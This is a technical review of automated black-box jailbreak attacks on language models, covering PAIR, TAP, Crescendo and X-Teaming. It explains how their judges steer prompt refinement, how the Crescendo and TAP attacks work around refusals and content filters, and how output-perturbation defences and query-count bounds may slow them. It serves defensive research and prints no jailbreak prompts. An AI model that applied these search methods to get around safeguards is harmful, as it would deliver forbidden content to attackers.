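# Judge feedback in automated jailbreak attacks, and defences that alter model output

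## How an automated attack learns from a judge

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce the forbidden content anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Researchers have since built programs that search for jailbreaks. Such a program sends a prompt to the model under attack, called the target model, then examines the reply and writes the next prompt based on it.

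Many of these programs are black-box attacks, which have access only to the text the target model returns, not to its weights or internal states. To improve a prompt, such a program needs some measure of how close the last reply came to the goal. This measure usually comes from another language model, the judge, which may return a yes or no, a score, or a score with reasons.

Each reply therefore gives the attacker some information about what works, and the provider of the target model controls the reply. Defences known as output perturbation use this control to disrupt the attacker's search by changing what the model returns. How much a changed reply can disrupt the search depends on how the attack uses the judge's verdict.

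### The refinement loop

The cycle has four parts. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, an in-loop judge compares the reply with the harmful goal, and an updater rewrites the prompt in the light of the verdict. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, a paper on rewording replies so that the judge misreads them, write this as a set of equations. With G for the goal, Q for the prompt and t for the number of the attempt, they amount to:

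Aₜ = V(Qₜ)

(sₜ, rₜ) = J(Aₜ, G)

Qₜ₊₁ = U(Qₜ, Aₜ, sₜ, rₜ)

V is the target model (for "victim"), J is the judge and U is the updater. A is the target's reply, s is the judge's score, and r is anything else the judge supplies, such as a reason or a level of confidence. If the judge answers only yes or no, s takes two values and r is empty.

The updater receives both the reply A and the judge's verdict on it. A language model in that role can learn a lot from the reply itself, such as which part of a request the target model refused. Changing the reply therefore changes the updater's input both directly and through the judge's verdict.

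A single model often serves as both attacker model and updater. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that splits conversational attacks into interchangeable parts, separates the two jobs. Prompt generation begins a new step in the conversation, while refinement repairs a prompt that has just failed. The benchmark also separates out flow control, the rule for whether to go on, retry, start again or stop.

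Flow control matters most in multi-turn attacks, which work towards the goal over several exchanges and run the refinement loop within each turn. In the version that Gong and colleagues describe, the attack revises its current prompt until a reply scores higher than every earlier one, then moves to the next turn. It also stops revising the prompt when it reaches the revision limit. If a reply gets the maximum score at any turn, the whole attack ends and counts as a success.

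### Three uses of a verdict

An attack can use a judge's verdicts to rank candidate prompts and keep the best, to guide the next revision, and to decide when to stop. Most attacks end the search as soon as the in-loop judge returns a verdict of success, which is known as early stopping. Four well-known attacks combine these uses differently.

- PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used verdicts to direct revisions and to stop: each failed prompt went back to the attacker model with its reply and score, and the first success ended the search.
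- TAP, from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, used them in all three ways, since it grew several variants of each prompt, kept the ten with the highest scores, passed the scores back to the attacker model, and stopped at a 10 out of 10.
- Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) automated in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, relied on verdicts mainly for direction, feeding a success flag and a percentage back into the writing of the next question until it reached the goal.
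- X-Teaming, from Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, scores every turn from 1 to 5, revises the prompt when the score falls below that of the turn before, and stops at a 5.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups PAIR and TAP with gradient-based attacks in one "feedback-based" class. An attacker with full access to the target model's weights can use gradients to find which small change to the prompt will help. A black-box attacker has no gradients and uses the judge's score as a rough substitute.

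The substitute does not need a fine scale. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's ten-point scale with a yes or no and attacked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The attack succeeded on 86% of goals, against 84% with the full scale, and needed about as many queries (23.4 on average, against 22.5). The two versions performed alike, since the difference in success was a single goal out of 50. Under a yes-or-no judge, every failed prompt has the same score, so TAP's choice of which ten to keep becomes arbitrary. Ranking by score therefore added little in this test. The attack still had the replies to work from and a signal to stop.

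Early stopping saves queries, which cost money and may draw the provider's attention. It also means that the search ends if the judge reports a false success, whereas if the judge misses a real one, the attack usually continues and may find another.

### Where the information escapes

The attacker usually controls the judge, running it on their own machine or account with instructions they chose. The provider of the target model does not know which model the judge is or what scoring scale it uses, and cannot switch it off or correct it. But as Gong and colleagues point out, the reply is the only thing that passes from the target model to the attacker's judge. The provider can therefore interfere by altering the reply.

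Providers already interfere with attacks by refusing or blocking requests. A visible refusal also gives the attacker feedback, though it is cruder than the judge's. The automated version of Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues, collects this feedback with a "Refusal Judge" that checks whether the target model has declined or a content filter has intervened. If so, the attack deletes the question from the target model's context and tries another wording, up to ten times. The failed question stays in the attacker model's context, labelled as refused or filtered.

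A block can thus keep harmful text from the attacker and still help the search. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP against target models behind Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. Whenever the classifier marked a reply as unsafe, the attacker received a stock refusal instead. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the attack's success rate fell only from 84% to 80%, while the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 33.9. The largest drop among the nine target models was 20 percentage points, on Google's PaLM 2, and on three models the success rate rose slightly. These are old models and an early filter, so the figures don't indicate how well the attack would work on current systems, but they do show that the search can work around blocks.

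### A toy search

An invented example shows how a wrong verdict can affect an attack. The judge scores replies from 1 to 10. The attack always revises its highest-scoring prompt so far, discards any revision that doesn't score higher, and stops when a reply scores 10. It has a query budget of five, the number of prompts it may send to the target model.

With an accurate judge, the scores are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10. Each revision improves on the last, and the fifth query is a jailbreak. The other two runs each contain one false score.

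| Run | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Jailbreak at the fifth query |
| One false 10 | 10 (true score 1) | not sent | not sent | not sent | not sent | Search ends with a useless prompt |
| One false 6 | 1 | 6 (true score 2) | 4, discarded | 3, discarded | 4, discarded | Budget runs out |

The false 10 ends the attack, which records a success and returns a prompt that does not work. Four more revisions would have produced a working prompt. A larger budget would not have helped, because the attack had already stopped.

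The false 6 harms the search more slowly. It makes prompt 2, whose true score is 2, the best so far. The third prompt is a real improvement, with a true score of 4, but the attack discards it because 4 is lower than 6. Every later revision starts from prompt 2 and must score at least 7 to replace it. That requires a gain of five points over prompt 2's true score in one step, when the largest single gain in the accurate run was four. The updater also receives the 6 as evidence that prompt 2 is nearly right, so it tends to keep features that should be removed. In this case a larger budget might save the search, since a lucky revision could still score 7 or higher.

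The effect of a false score depends on the rule the attack follows. X-Teaming compares each score with the previous one, so if an accurate 4 followed a false 6, it would treat the change as a drop and rewrite a prompt that had in fact made progress. PAIR runs 30 short searches in parallel, with at most three prompts in each. A false score partway through a search can therefore affect few later prompts, though a false success still ends the search.

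Mehrotra and colleagues accidentally produced something very like the false 10 when they tried cheaper in-loop judges in TAP, although nobody was defending the target model. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack had succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of goals. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, it succeeded on 4% and stopped after an average of 4.4 queries. A simple check for stock phrases of refusal also led to 4% success, after an average of 5.6 queries. Both judges repeatedly classed failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the attack early. GPT-3.5 Turbo also took over the separate job of removing off-topic prompts, which may have affected its result. But the phrase check removed no prompts and the attack failed in the same way, which suggests that stopping early was the cause.

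### Test goals and the grading judge

To measure how often an attack works, researchers run it on a fixed list of harmful goals and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals for which they count the attack as successful. Two lists are especially common. AdvBench comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues. Most black-box studies use a subset of 50 goals chosen by Chao and colleagues, and both TAP and Crescendo have been tested on it. The full list is repetitive. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs, so an attack that does well on one topic can raise its ASR considerably. HarmBench, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, is larger and more varied, with 510 harmful behaviours and its own classifier to decide whether a reply fulfils one. Studies of multi-turn attacks commonly use a standard subset of 159 behaviours.

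After the search has ended, a grading judge, which can be a model or a person, decides for the experimenters which attempts succeeded. Several of the best-known papers had the in-loop judge do this too. This is a problem because the search presents reply after reply until the in-loop judge accepts one, rightly or wrongly, and so it finds that judge's mistakes.

The error rates of actual judges show how serious this could be. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but it called 16% of the failed attempts jailbreaks. Llama Guard did so for only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The team chose it both to steer PAIR and to grade the results. If each failed reply had an independent 7% chance of passing as a success, the chance of at least one false success in ten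 failures would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real errors are not independent, and a flat refusal is presumably harder to mistake for a jailbreak than a vague half-answer, so the true figure should be lower, though still well above 7%.

Comparisons between judges support this, though unevenly. GPT-4 guided TAP's attacks and also graded them for the main results. Mehrotra and colleagues then graded the same attacks by hand, without knowing which method had produced each reply. The success rate fell from 90% to 74% against GPT-4 and from 98% to 70% against PaLM 2, but rose from 76% to 80% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rahman and colleagues likewise used X-Teaming's own judge to determine the reported success rates, which run as high as 98%. They found that it agreed with HarmBench's classifier on 84.5% of cases, which is respectable but still means the two disagreed on roughly one case in six.

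Zhang and colleagues found much wider gaps. They compared the success rate of each of five multi-turn attacks according to its own judge with the rate when three different judges had to agree that the attack succeeded. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo fell from 74.2% to 64.8% and X-Teaming from 87.9% to 72.6%. Foot-In-The-Door, which used a lenient yes-or-no judge, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Requiring two more judges to agree can only lower a rate, so some of each drop comes from the method. But a uniformly stricter standard would not explain why Foot-In-The-Door scored above Crescendo on the first measure and far below it on the second.

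A separate grading judge can also be wrong. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade all 17 attacks in their comparison and checked its grades against human labels on 640 replies. The two agreed in 94.84% of cases. Such a check gives readers some idea of how far to trust the percentages.

Tests of output perturbation must separate the in-loop judge from the final measure of success, because the defence is designed to make that judge wrong. Gong and colleagues therefore ignore the in-loop judge when they count successes. They take the target model's original, unreworded reply from the point where the attack ended and apply the same check that they use for an undefended model. If they had used the in-loop verdict, every false 10 would have counted as a jailbreak, and a defence that ended every search at the first query would have shown an attack success rate of 100%.

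## The earlier case: adding noise to the outputs of image classifiers

Researchers were testing output perturbation as a defence for image classifiers in 2021, two years before PAIR. A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker alters the image, in ways a person would hardly notice, until the classifier picks a wrong label.

A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's scores, but can work by trial and error because the scores show whether the latest change to the image helped. This feedback is numerical and the attacker uses it directly, without a judge, which makes it possible to calculate how much noise will hide it.

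### Estimating a slope from two scores

In the simplest case the attacker tracks one score, f(x), say the score that image x gets for its correct label, and tries to lower it. The attack picks a random direction u, which specifies a small change to every pixel, takes a step of size h in that direction, and compares the two scores:

slope ≈ (f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h

A negative slope means that moving along u lowers the score. The attack combines the slopes for many directions to estimate the gradient. Other attacks use random search, which skips the division and keeps a step if it lowers the score. Both methods depend on the difference between two nearby outputs, and that difference is usually tiny.

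Suppose the defender adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each output of f. The variances of the two noise terms add, so the noise in the difference between two outputs has standard deviation √2·σ. Dividing by h makes this √2·σ/h, which is large when h is small.

If σ = 0.0001, h = 0.001 and the true slope is 0.01, the step changes the score by only 0.00001, a tenth of σ. The noise in the slope estimate is about 0.14, fourteen times the true slope, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 47% of the time. With the same noise, an ordinary user may see a score of 0.8312 instead of 0.8313.

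The attacker can repeat both queries and average the results. After N repeats the noise shrinks to √2·σ/(h√N), which equals the true slope when N = 200. The attacker has then used 400 queries on a single direction and still gets the sign wrong about one time in six. With 800 repeats the error rate falls to about 2%. Because of the square root, ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many repeats for the same error rate.

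### Noise on the scores

In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) worked out this trade-off between noise and queries and then tested it on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They added noise with σ from 0.000001 to 0.1 to scores between 0 and 1. In the main tests, the attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label within a limit of 20,000 to one million iterations. The table gives the success rates of five of the attacks.

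| Images and attack | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ZOO | 99% | 29% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 100% | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, GenAttack | 99% | 22% | 10% |
| ImageNet, NES | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| ImageNet, SimBA (pixel version) | 100% | 2% | 0% |

With ten classes, a random guess matches the chosen label 10% of the time, so the lowest MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are close to chance. The classifiers lost almost no accuracy at noise levels up to 0.02. Noise also disrupted attacks that used only the predicted label, because it flipped the label of images near the boundary between two classes. The success rate of one such attack, Sign-OPT, fell from 100% to 30% on ImageNet at σ = 0.0001.

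When Aithal and Li rounded the scores from 32 bits to as few as 2, the attacks they tried succeeded as often as before. Rounding makes the scores coarser but does not randomly reverse comparisons between them. TAP likewise succeeded with a yes-or-no judge.

The defence was also weaker when the attacker had another source of guidance. An attack called P-RGF is guided partly by a second classifier that the attacker owns. When any wrong label counted as success, the attack still succeeded on 36% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.01, down from 98%.

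### Averaging and larger steps

Aithal and Li also tested attackers who repeat each query and average the outputs. Against noise of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's success rate rose from 42% without repeats to 46% with 10, 59% with 100 and 54% with 1,000. They concluded that the defence was robust. But by the square-root rule, averaging 100 outputs should cut the noise to a tenth, and AutoZOOM had succeeded 57% of the time at that noise level. Averaging therefore recovered about as much of the attack's success as the rule predicts, though it took a hundred times the queries. On MNIST it recovered less, reaching 45% with 100 repeats, against 59% at a tenth of the noise.

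The attacker can also take larger steps, since the noise in the slope is proportional to σ/h. A related defence adds noise to the image before classifying it, which changes the scores indirectly. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even a little noise neutralised most query attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, objected that such results overestimate how well small noise works, because an attacker can take larger steps. When the noise and the step were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But a large step gives a poorer estimate of the local slope. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

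Qin and colleagues also showed that averaging leaves fewer queries for the search, which can cancel out its benefit. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, repeating each query ten times cut the failure rate of Square, a random-search attack, from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same number of repeats slightly raised NES's failure rate, from 76% to 78%. With ten times the budget, it fell to 69%.

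In a follow-up, *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Aithal and Li added noise only when the classifier's confidence was low, as it often is in the middle of an attack. They reported attack success rates of almost zero on ImageNet, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) applied the 2022 paper's output noise to the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the Square attack still succeeded on 88% of ImageNet images and 66% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% without a defence. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 search steps, averaging over ten queries raised Square's success rate from 57% to 70%.

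These figures show that the near-zero rates depended on the attack and the attacker's goal. They don't directly contradict the 2021 results, because the attacker now needed only to cause some wrong label, which is easier than causing a chosen one, and the noise had a different scale.

### Scores that point the wrong way

An attacker can remove random noise by repeating a query and averaging the scores, because the errors cancel out. If the defender always alters the same output in the same way, repeating the query returns the same altered score and the attacker learns nothing new. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, gives this as a reason to avoid fresh randomness on every query.

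Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) had already built a defence of this kind, AAA, in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. It alters the margin, the gap between the logits of the top label and the runner-up, which an attacker tries to push below zero. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals and, within each interval, makes the apparent margin rise as the true margin falls. With intervals of length 6, a true margin between 0 and 6 appears as 6 minus the true value, and one between 6 and 12 appears as 18 minus the true value. The table follows a hypothetical search that keeps a change only if the margin appears to fall.

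| Candidate | True margin | Margin shown | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 6.5 | 11.5 | Starting point |
| First change | 5.5 | 0.5 | Keep |
| Second change | 4 | 2 | Discard |
| Third change | 2 | 4 | Discard |

The first change crosses into a new interval and looks like a huge improvement. After that, every real improvement looks like a setback unless a single step takes the true margin below zero, so the search gets stuck like the toy search with the false 6. The full method also adjusts the scores to keep the classifier's reported confidence accurate, and it almost never changes the winning label.

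Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 against the Square attack. After 2,500 queries, the undefended classifier labelled 0.09% of images correctly. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, kept accuracy at 67.44%, and AAA kept it at 80.59%. Before the attack, accuracy was about 95% with or without AAA.

An attacker who knows that a defence follows a fixed rule can adapt to it. Chen and colleagues tested this by making Square search in the opposite direction. After 100 queries, accuracy under AAA was 57%, compared with 81% against the ordinary attack. They then replaced the straight reversal with a sine curve, so that the margin shown rises in some places and falls in others. This version kept accuracy above 76% against both the reversed search and one that tried both directions. They also argued that real attackers would not know which defence they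 faced and would find it difficult to work out.

Two groups later broke the sine version with almost the same idea. Their attacks start by trying to lower the margin, then switch between raising and lowering it whenever they get stuck. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran this attack on an ImageNet classifier with 2,500 queries. Accuracy under the original AAA fell from 79.9% to 17.5%, and under the sine version from 61.7% to 41.5%.

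Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and the success rate against the sine version rose from 46% to 81%. Each success took 2,946 queries on average, about 25 times as many as Square needed against an undefended classifier, so the defence still slowed attacks. The high query count also explains why the earlier test, which ended after 100 queries, could miss the weakness.

Newer defences are designed to prevent this kind of alternation. Fu and colleagues broke the reversed intervals into many short pieces. A lower true margin appears lower in some pieces and higher in others, so an attacker can't rely on either direction for long. Across four versions of Square, accuracy on the same ImageNet classifier never fell below 66%.

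*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) used the classifier's gradients to choose scores that point the attacker away from the true direction. On one ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 queries, this cut Square's success rate from 98% to 34%. The averaging attack reached 24% and the alternating attack 30%, both lower than ordinary Square, so they were probably not the best attacks on this defence. An attack designed for it might do better. The defence also distorted the scores about twice as much as AAA did, which matters to users who rely on them.

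### What carries over to language models

A jailbreak attack also searches by comparing feedback, so a defence that reverses enough comparisons can trap it. If the provider of a language model alters each reply at random, the attacker can resend the prompt and average the judge's scores for several replies, as with noise added to an image classifier. The alterations may lower the mutual information, which is the average number of bits each reply reveals about what works, but repeated replies supply more. Averaging does not remove an alteration that is the same every time, though an attacker may learn to recognise it or search around it, as happened with AAA.

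The attacker can also run the judge several times on a single reply without sending the target model more queries. This averages out the judge's own inconsistency but not the provider's alteration, because the judge reads the same text each time.

The slope calculation itself does not carry over to jailbreak attacks. Tiny noise ruins the slope estimate for a classifier because the attacker divides the change in output by a tiny step. In a jailbreak attack, the attacker model may rewrite whole sentences of a prompt between attempts, and the judge's score can then move by several points out of ten. A defence would have to shift the score by a similar amount to change which attempt scores higher.

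The provider of a language model has no score to adjust, so it can only change the words of the reply, as Gong and colleagues do, and hope that the judge responds as intended. The new wording must also remain useful to ordinary users, and no change of wording is as small as a change to the fourth decimal place of a score.

The updater can also use the reply itself for guidance. Noise was less effective against P-RGF, which similarly used a second classifier for guidance.

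However, a defence can more easily mislead a jailbreak attacker about whether the attack has succeeded. Someone attacking a classifier knows the correct label and can see when the classifier's answer is wrong, and AAA was designed not to change that answer. A jailbreak attack relies on its in-loop judge to detect success, so a changed reply can end the search early, like the false 10 in the toy example.

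## Measuring the leak in bits per query

For an image classifier, the square-root rule gives the number of repeats an attacker needs to overcome a given amount of noise. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposed a comparable rule for language models, which converts the information in each reply into a minimum number of queries. A provider could use it to work out how much protection it gains by revealing less. Attackers who learn less per query do need more queries, but they can succeed with fewer than the minimum the rule gives for a yes-or-no question, and the rule fits a jailbreak search only loosely.

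### From bits to queries

The rule involves two quantities. The signal, Z, is everything the attacker sees after one query. It always includes the text of the answer and may include the model's visible reasoning or its token probabilities, which are the chances the model gave to each word or piece of a word. The target property, T, is the fact the attacker wants to learn, such as whether an attack succeeds. The mutual information between them is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T:

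I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If T is a yes-or-no fact and the chance of a yes is p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely and a judge's verdict is right 90% of the time in either case. The attacker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has H(0.9) = 0.47 bits left after the verdict, so the verdict gives the attacker 0.53 bits. A verdict that is right 60% of the time gives only 0.03 bits.

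Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem states that an attacker who will accept a probability ε of being wrong needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For ε = 0.01 the numerator is 6.64, so the minimum is about 13 queries with the 90% verdict and about 230 with the 60% verdict. Reducing the error has a smaller effect, since cutting it from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the minimum. By a second theorem, a good strategy needs no more than this minimum plus a constant. Together the two theorems imply that N is of order log(1/ε)/I.

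### The experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the rule on seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to jailbreak the models, to extract system prompts (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model), and to recover articles that they had made a model unlearn. Extraction and recovery counted as successful if the text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely two texts overlap. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier placed the reply in any harmful category, though such a reply may not have fulfilled the request.

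The attacker saw the answer alone, with token probabilities, with visible reasoning, or with both. Two adaptive attacks, PAIR and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), used this information to choose the next prompt. GCG adds a string of tokens to the prompt and improves it one token at a time. A non-adaptive attack repeatedly paraphrased the original request without using the replies. Each attack could send up to 2,000 queries.

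Nobody can calculate the mutual information between long texts and outcomes exactly, so Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it. They trained a network, built on the small language model RoBERTa, to tell true pairs of signal and outcome from mismatched ones. The better the network does this, the more information the signal must contain about the outcome. They used three versions of the method, known as variational lower bounds, and took the highest estimate.

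They then plotted the number of queries, N, against the estimated leak, I, on logarithmic scales. If N is proportional to 1/I, the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
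| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The adaptive slopes are very close to −1. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none differs significantly from −1 (p > 0.05), although they list a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This inconsistency matters little, because each listed p-value is the lowest of three, one for each kind of attack, and about one in 21 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance.

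The contrast with the non-adaptive attack is less informative than it looks. That attack ignored the token probabilities and the reasoning, so showing them could not speed it up, and its slope should be near zero.

The slopes also cannot confirm the minimum itself, because if the true minimum were a quarter of the stated one, the line would sit lower on the plot but have the same slope. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the formula's minimum. But real attacks don't use all the information they receive, so they could all stay above the line even if a better attack could go below it.

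### The cost of showing more

The attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers. Showing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that either addition leaks roughly half a bit more per query. Their results section reports about a tenfold reduction in queries when the attacker sees both, which is inconsistent with the tenfold to hundredfold reduction in their conclusion.

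If N is proportional to 1/I and an extra half a bit per query cuts the number of queries from 1,000 to 30, the answers alone must have leaked only about 0.016 bits each. That is about as much information as a verdict that is right 57% of the time provides. Yet anyone who reads an answer can usually tell whether the model refused.

Other attacks have needed far fewer queries with text alone. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) lists averages of 35.3 calls per successful jailbreak for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP, including calls to the attacker model. A text-only attack in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) averaged between 4.9 and 79.3 queries on six models. It succeeded on at least 98% of goals for five of the models and 40% for the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4. It had an advantage because it began from prompt templates that earlier researchers had tailored to particular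 models.

The figure of a thousand queries therefore applies to the attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin ran, and may not hold for other attacks through text. GCG may account for part of the number because it works with token probabilities, which Kaneko and Baldwin estimated by sampling text from the target model when the attacker could not see them.

An attacker with more information does not always do better, because the attack may not use that information well. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text-only attack in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* succeeded on 98% of goals, while an attack that used token probabilities succeeded on 56%.

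Providers can withhold token probabilities altogether, and many hide their models' raw reasoning, though that reasoning may not stay hidden. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) examines whether users can extract it through prompts alone.

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. They estimated that less random models leaked less, and attacks on those models took more queries. A likely explanation is that varied replies give an attacker more chances to receive a harmful one. For a provider, then, this randomness is different from noise added to hide an outcome, which should make each reply less informative.

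### Why the stated minimum is too high

The theorem fails in a simple case. If T is a fixed yes-or-no fact and the signal always reveals it correctly, then I is 1 bit and one query is enough to learn T, but the formula requires at least 6.64 queries, which rounds up to seven.

The error lies in the last step of the proof, which starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result linking information to the chance of a wrong guess. For a yes-or-no T with equal odds, the argument runs as follows. The attacker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the final guess is wrong with probability ε, at most H(ε) bits remain, so the N signals must have supplied at least 1 − H(ε) bits. Each supplies at most I bits on average. Therefore

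N ≥ (1 − H(ε)) / I

Scarlett and Cevher's *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives this form for the yes-or-no case. Its numerator never exceeds 1, however small ε is, so Fano's inequality cannot produce a numerator of log₂(1/ε). Kaneko and Baldwin note that H(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But an upper limit on H(ε), the remaining uncertainty, does not imply that lower limit on the information collected. Substituting this upper limit into Fano's inequality shows only that N × I is at least 1 − log₂(1/ε), which is negative for ε = 0.01. Kaneko and Baldwin kept this step in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

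Fano's inequality gives a valid lower bound, but often a loose one. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) notes, in another setting, that it limits what any attacker can achieve but does not predict how well actual attacks will do. Two simple strategies give a more realistic estimate of how many queries an attacker needs. In a majority vote, the attacker collects a fixed odd number of verdicts and goes with the majority. In a sequential test, the attacker keeps a running count and stops when one answer is far enough ahead. The table gives the number of verdicts each strategy needs for an error of at most 1%, assuming that errors are independent across verdicts.

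| Verdict is right | Bits per verdict | Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum | Fano's minimum | Majority vote | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 230 | 32 | about 130 | 59 |

Both strategies beat Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum in every row. The sequential test is the same one they use to prove their second theorem.

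This matters to a provider that relies on the formula to set limits. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the institute where Kaneko and Baldwin work, advises combining rate limits with limited disclosure to keep the implied number of queries for an attack high enough. If each query yielded a 60% verdict, a limit of 200 queries would look safe by the formula, but an attacker would need only 59 on average. The leak estimates are also lower bounds, so the true leak may be larger and an attack may need even fewer queries.

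### When the formula is roughly right

The sequential test shows where log(1/ε) really comes from. If a verdict is right with probability a, each one shifts the odds between yes and no by a factor of a/(1 − a), usually towards the truth and sometimes away from it. Measured in bits, the average shift towards the truth is

D = (2a − 1) log₂(a / (1 − a))

For an error rate ε of 1%, the attacker needs odds of 99 to 1, or about log₂(1/ε) bits. The test therefore takes roughly log₂(1/ε)/D verdicts. For the 60% verdict, D is 0.117, which gives an estimate of 57 verdicts, close to the 59 in the table.

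D is a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. When verdicts are only slightly better than chance, D is about four times I, so the formula log(1/ε)/I scales correctly but gives a number about four times too high for this test. As verdicts approach perfect accuracy, the formula no longer works, because D grows without limit while I never exceeds 1 bit.

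Research on noisy yes-or-no questions gives the same result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) derived the minimum number of questions needed for several such problems in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*. Each minimum has one term that depends on the size of the problem, divided by the mutual information, and another that depends on the tolerated error, divided by the divergence. The two divisors are of the same order unless the answers are almost free of noise. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) finds the same two terms for searching an ordered list.

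The formula also holds when T has many possible values, as when an attacker wants to recover a hidden system prompt. The attacker must then collect enough bits to identify one text among many. With ε = 0.01 and a few hundred or more equally likely texts, Fano's inequality implies that the attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries.

In Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, the number of queries an attacker needs grows with log(1/ε) for any leak above zero and rises smoothly as the leak shrinks. They also describe a sharp change when a model starts to leak, from about 1/ε queries with almost no leak to log(1/ε) with even a small one, but the formula contains no such jump. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) also finds logarithmic growth for both adaptive and non-adaptive tests, which differ only in the multiplier. A defence that halves the leak therefore roughly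 doubles the number of queries an attacker needs, and there is no threshold below which attacks suddenly become impractical.

*Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, uses the formula to relate how fast an attacker's error falls to the number of bits leaked per query. But an error that falls faster than the formula allows for one bit per query does not prove that each query leaks more than one bit. If each verdict is right 99% of the time, the error of a majority vote eventually shrinks as fast as the formula would allow for a leak of 2.3 bits per query, although each verdict supplies only 0.92 bits.

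### One hidden fact or many outcomes

The theorem treats T as a single fact that stays the same while the attacker asks about it, which suits a hidden system prompt. But in a jailbreak search, each prompt has its own outcome, and an attacker who learns for certain that one prompt failed may learn nothing about the next.

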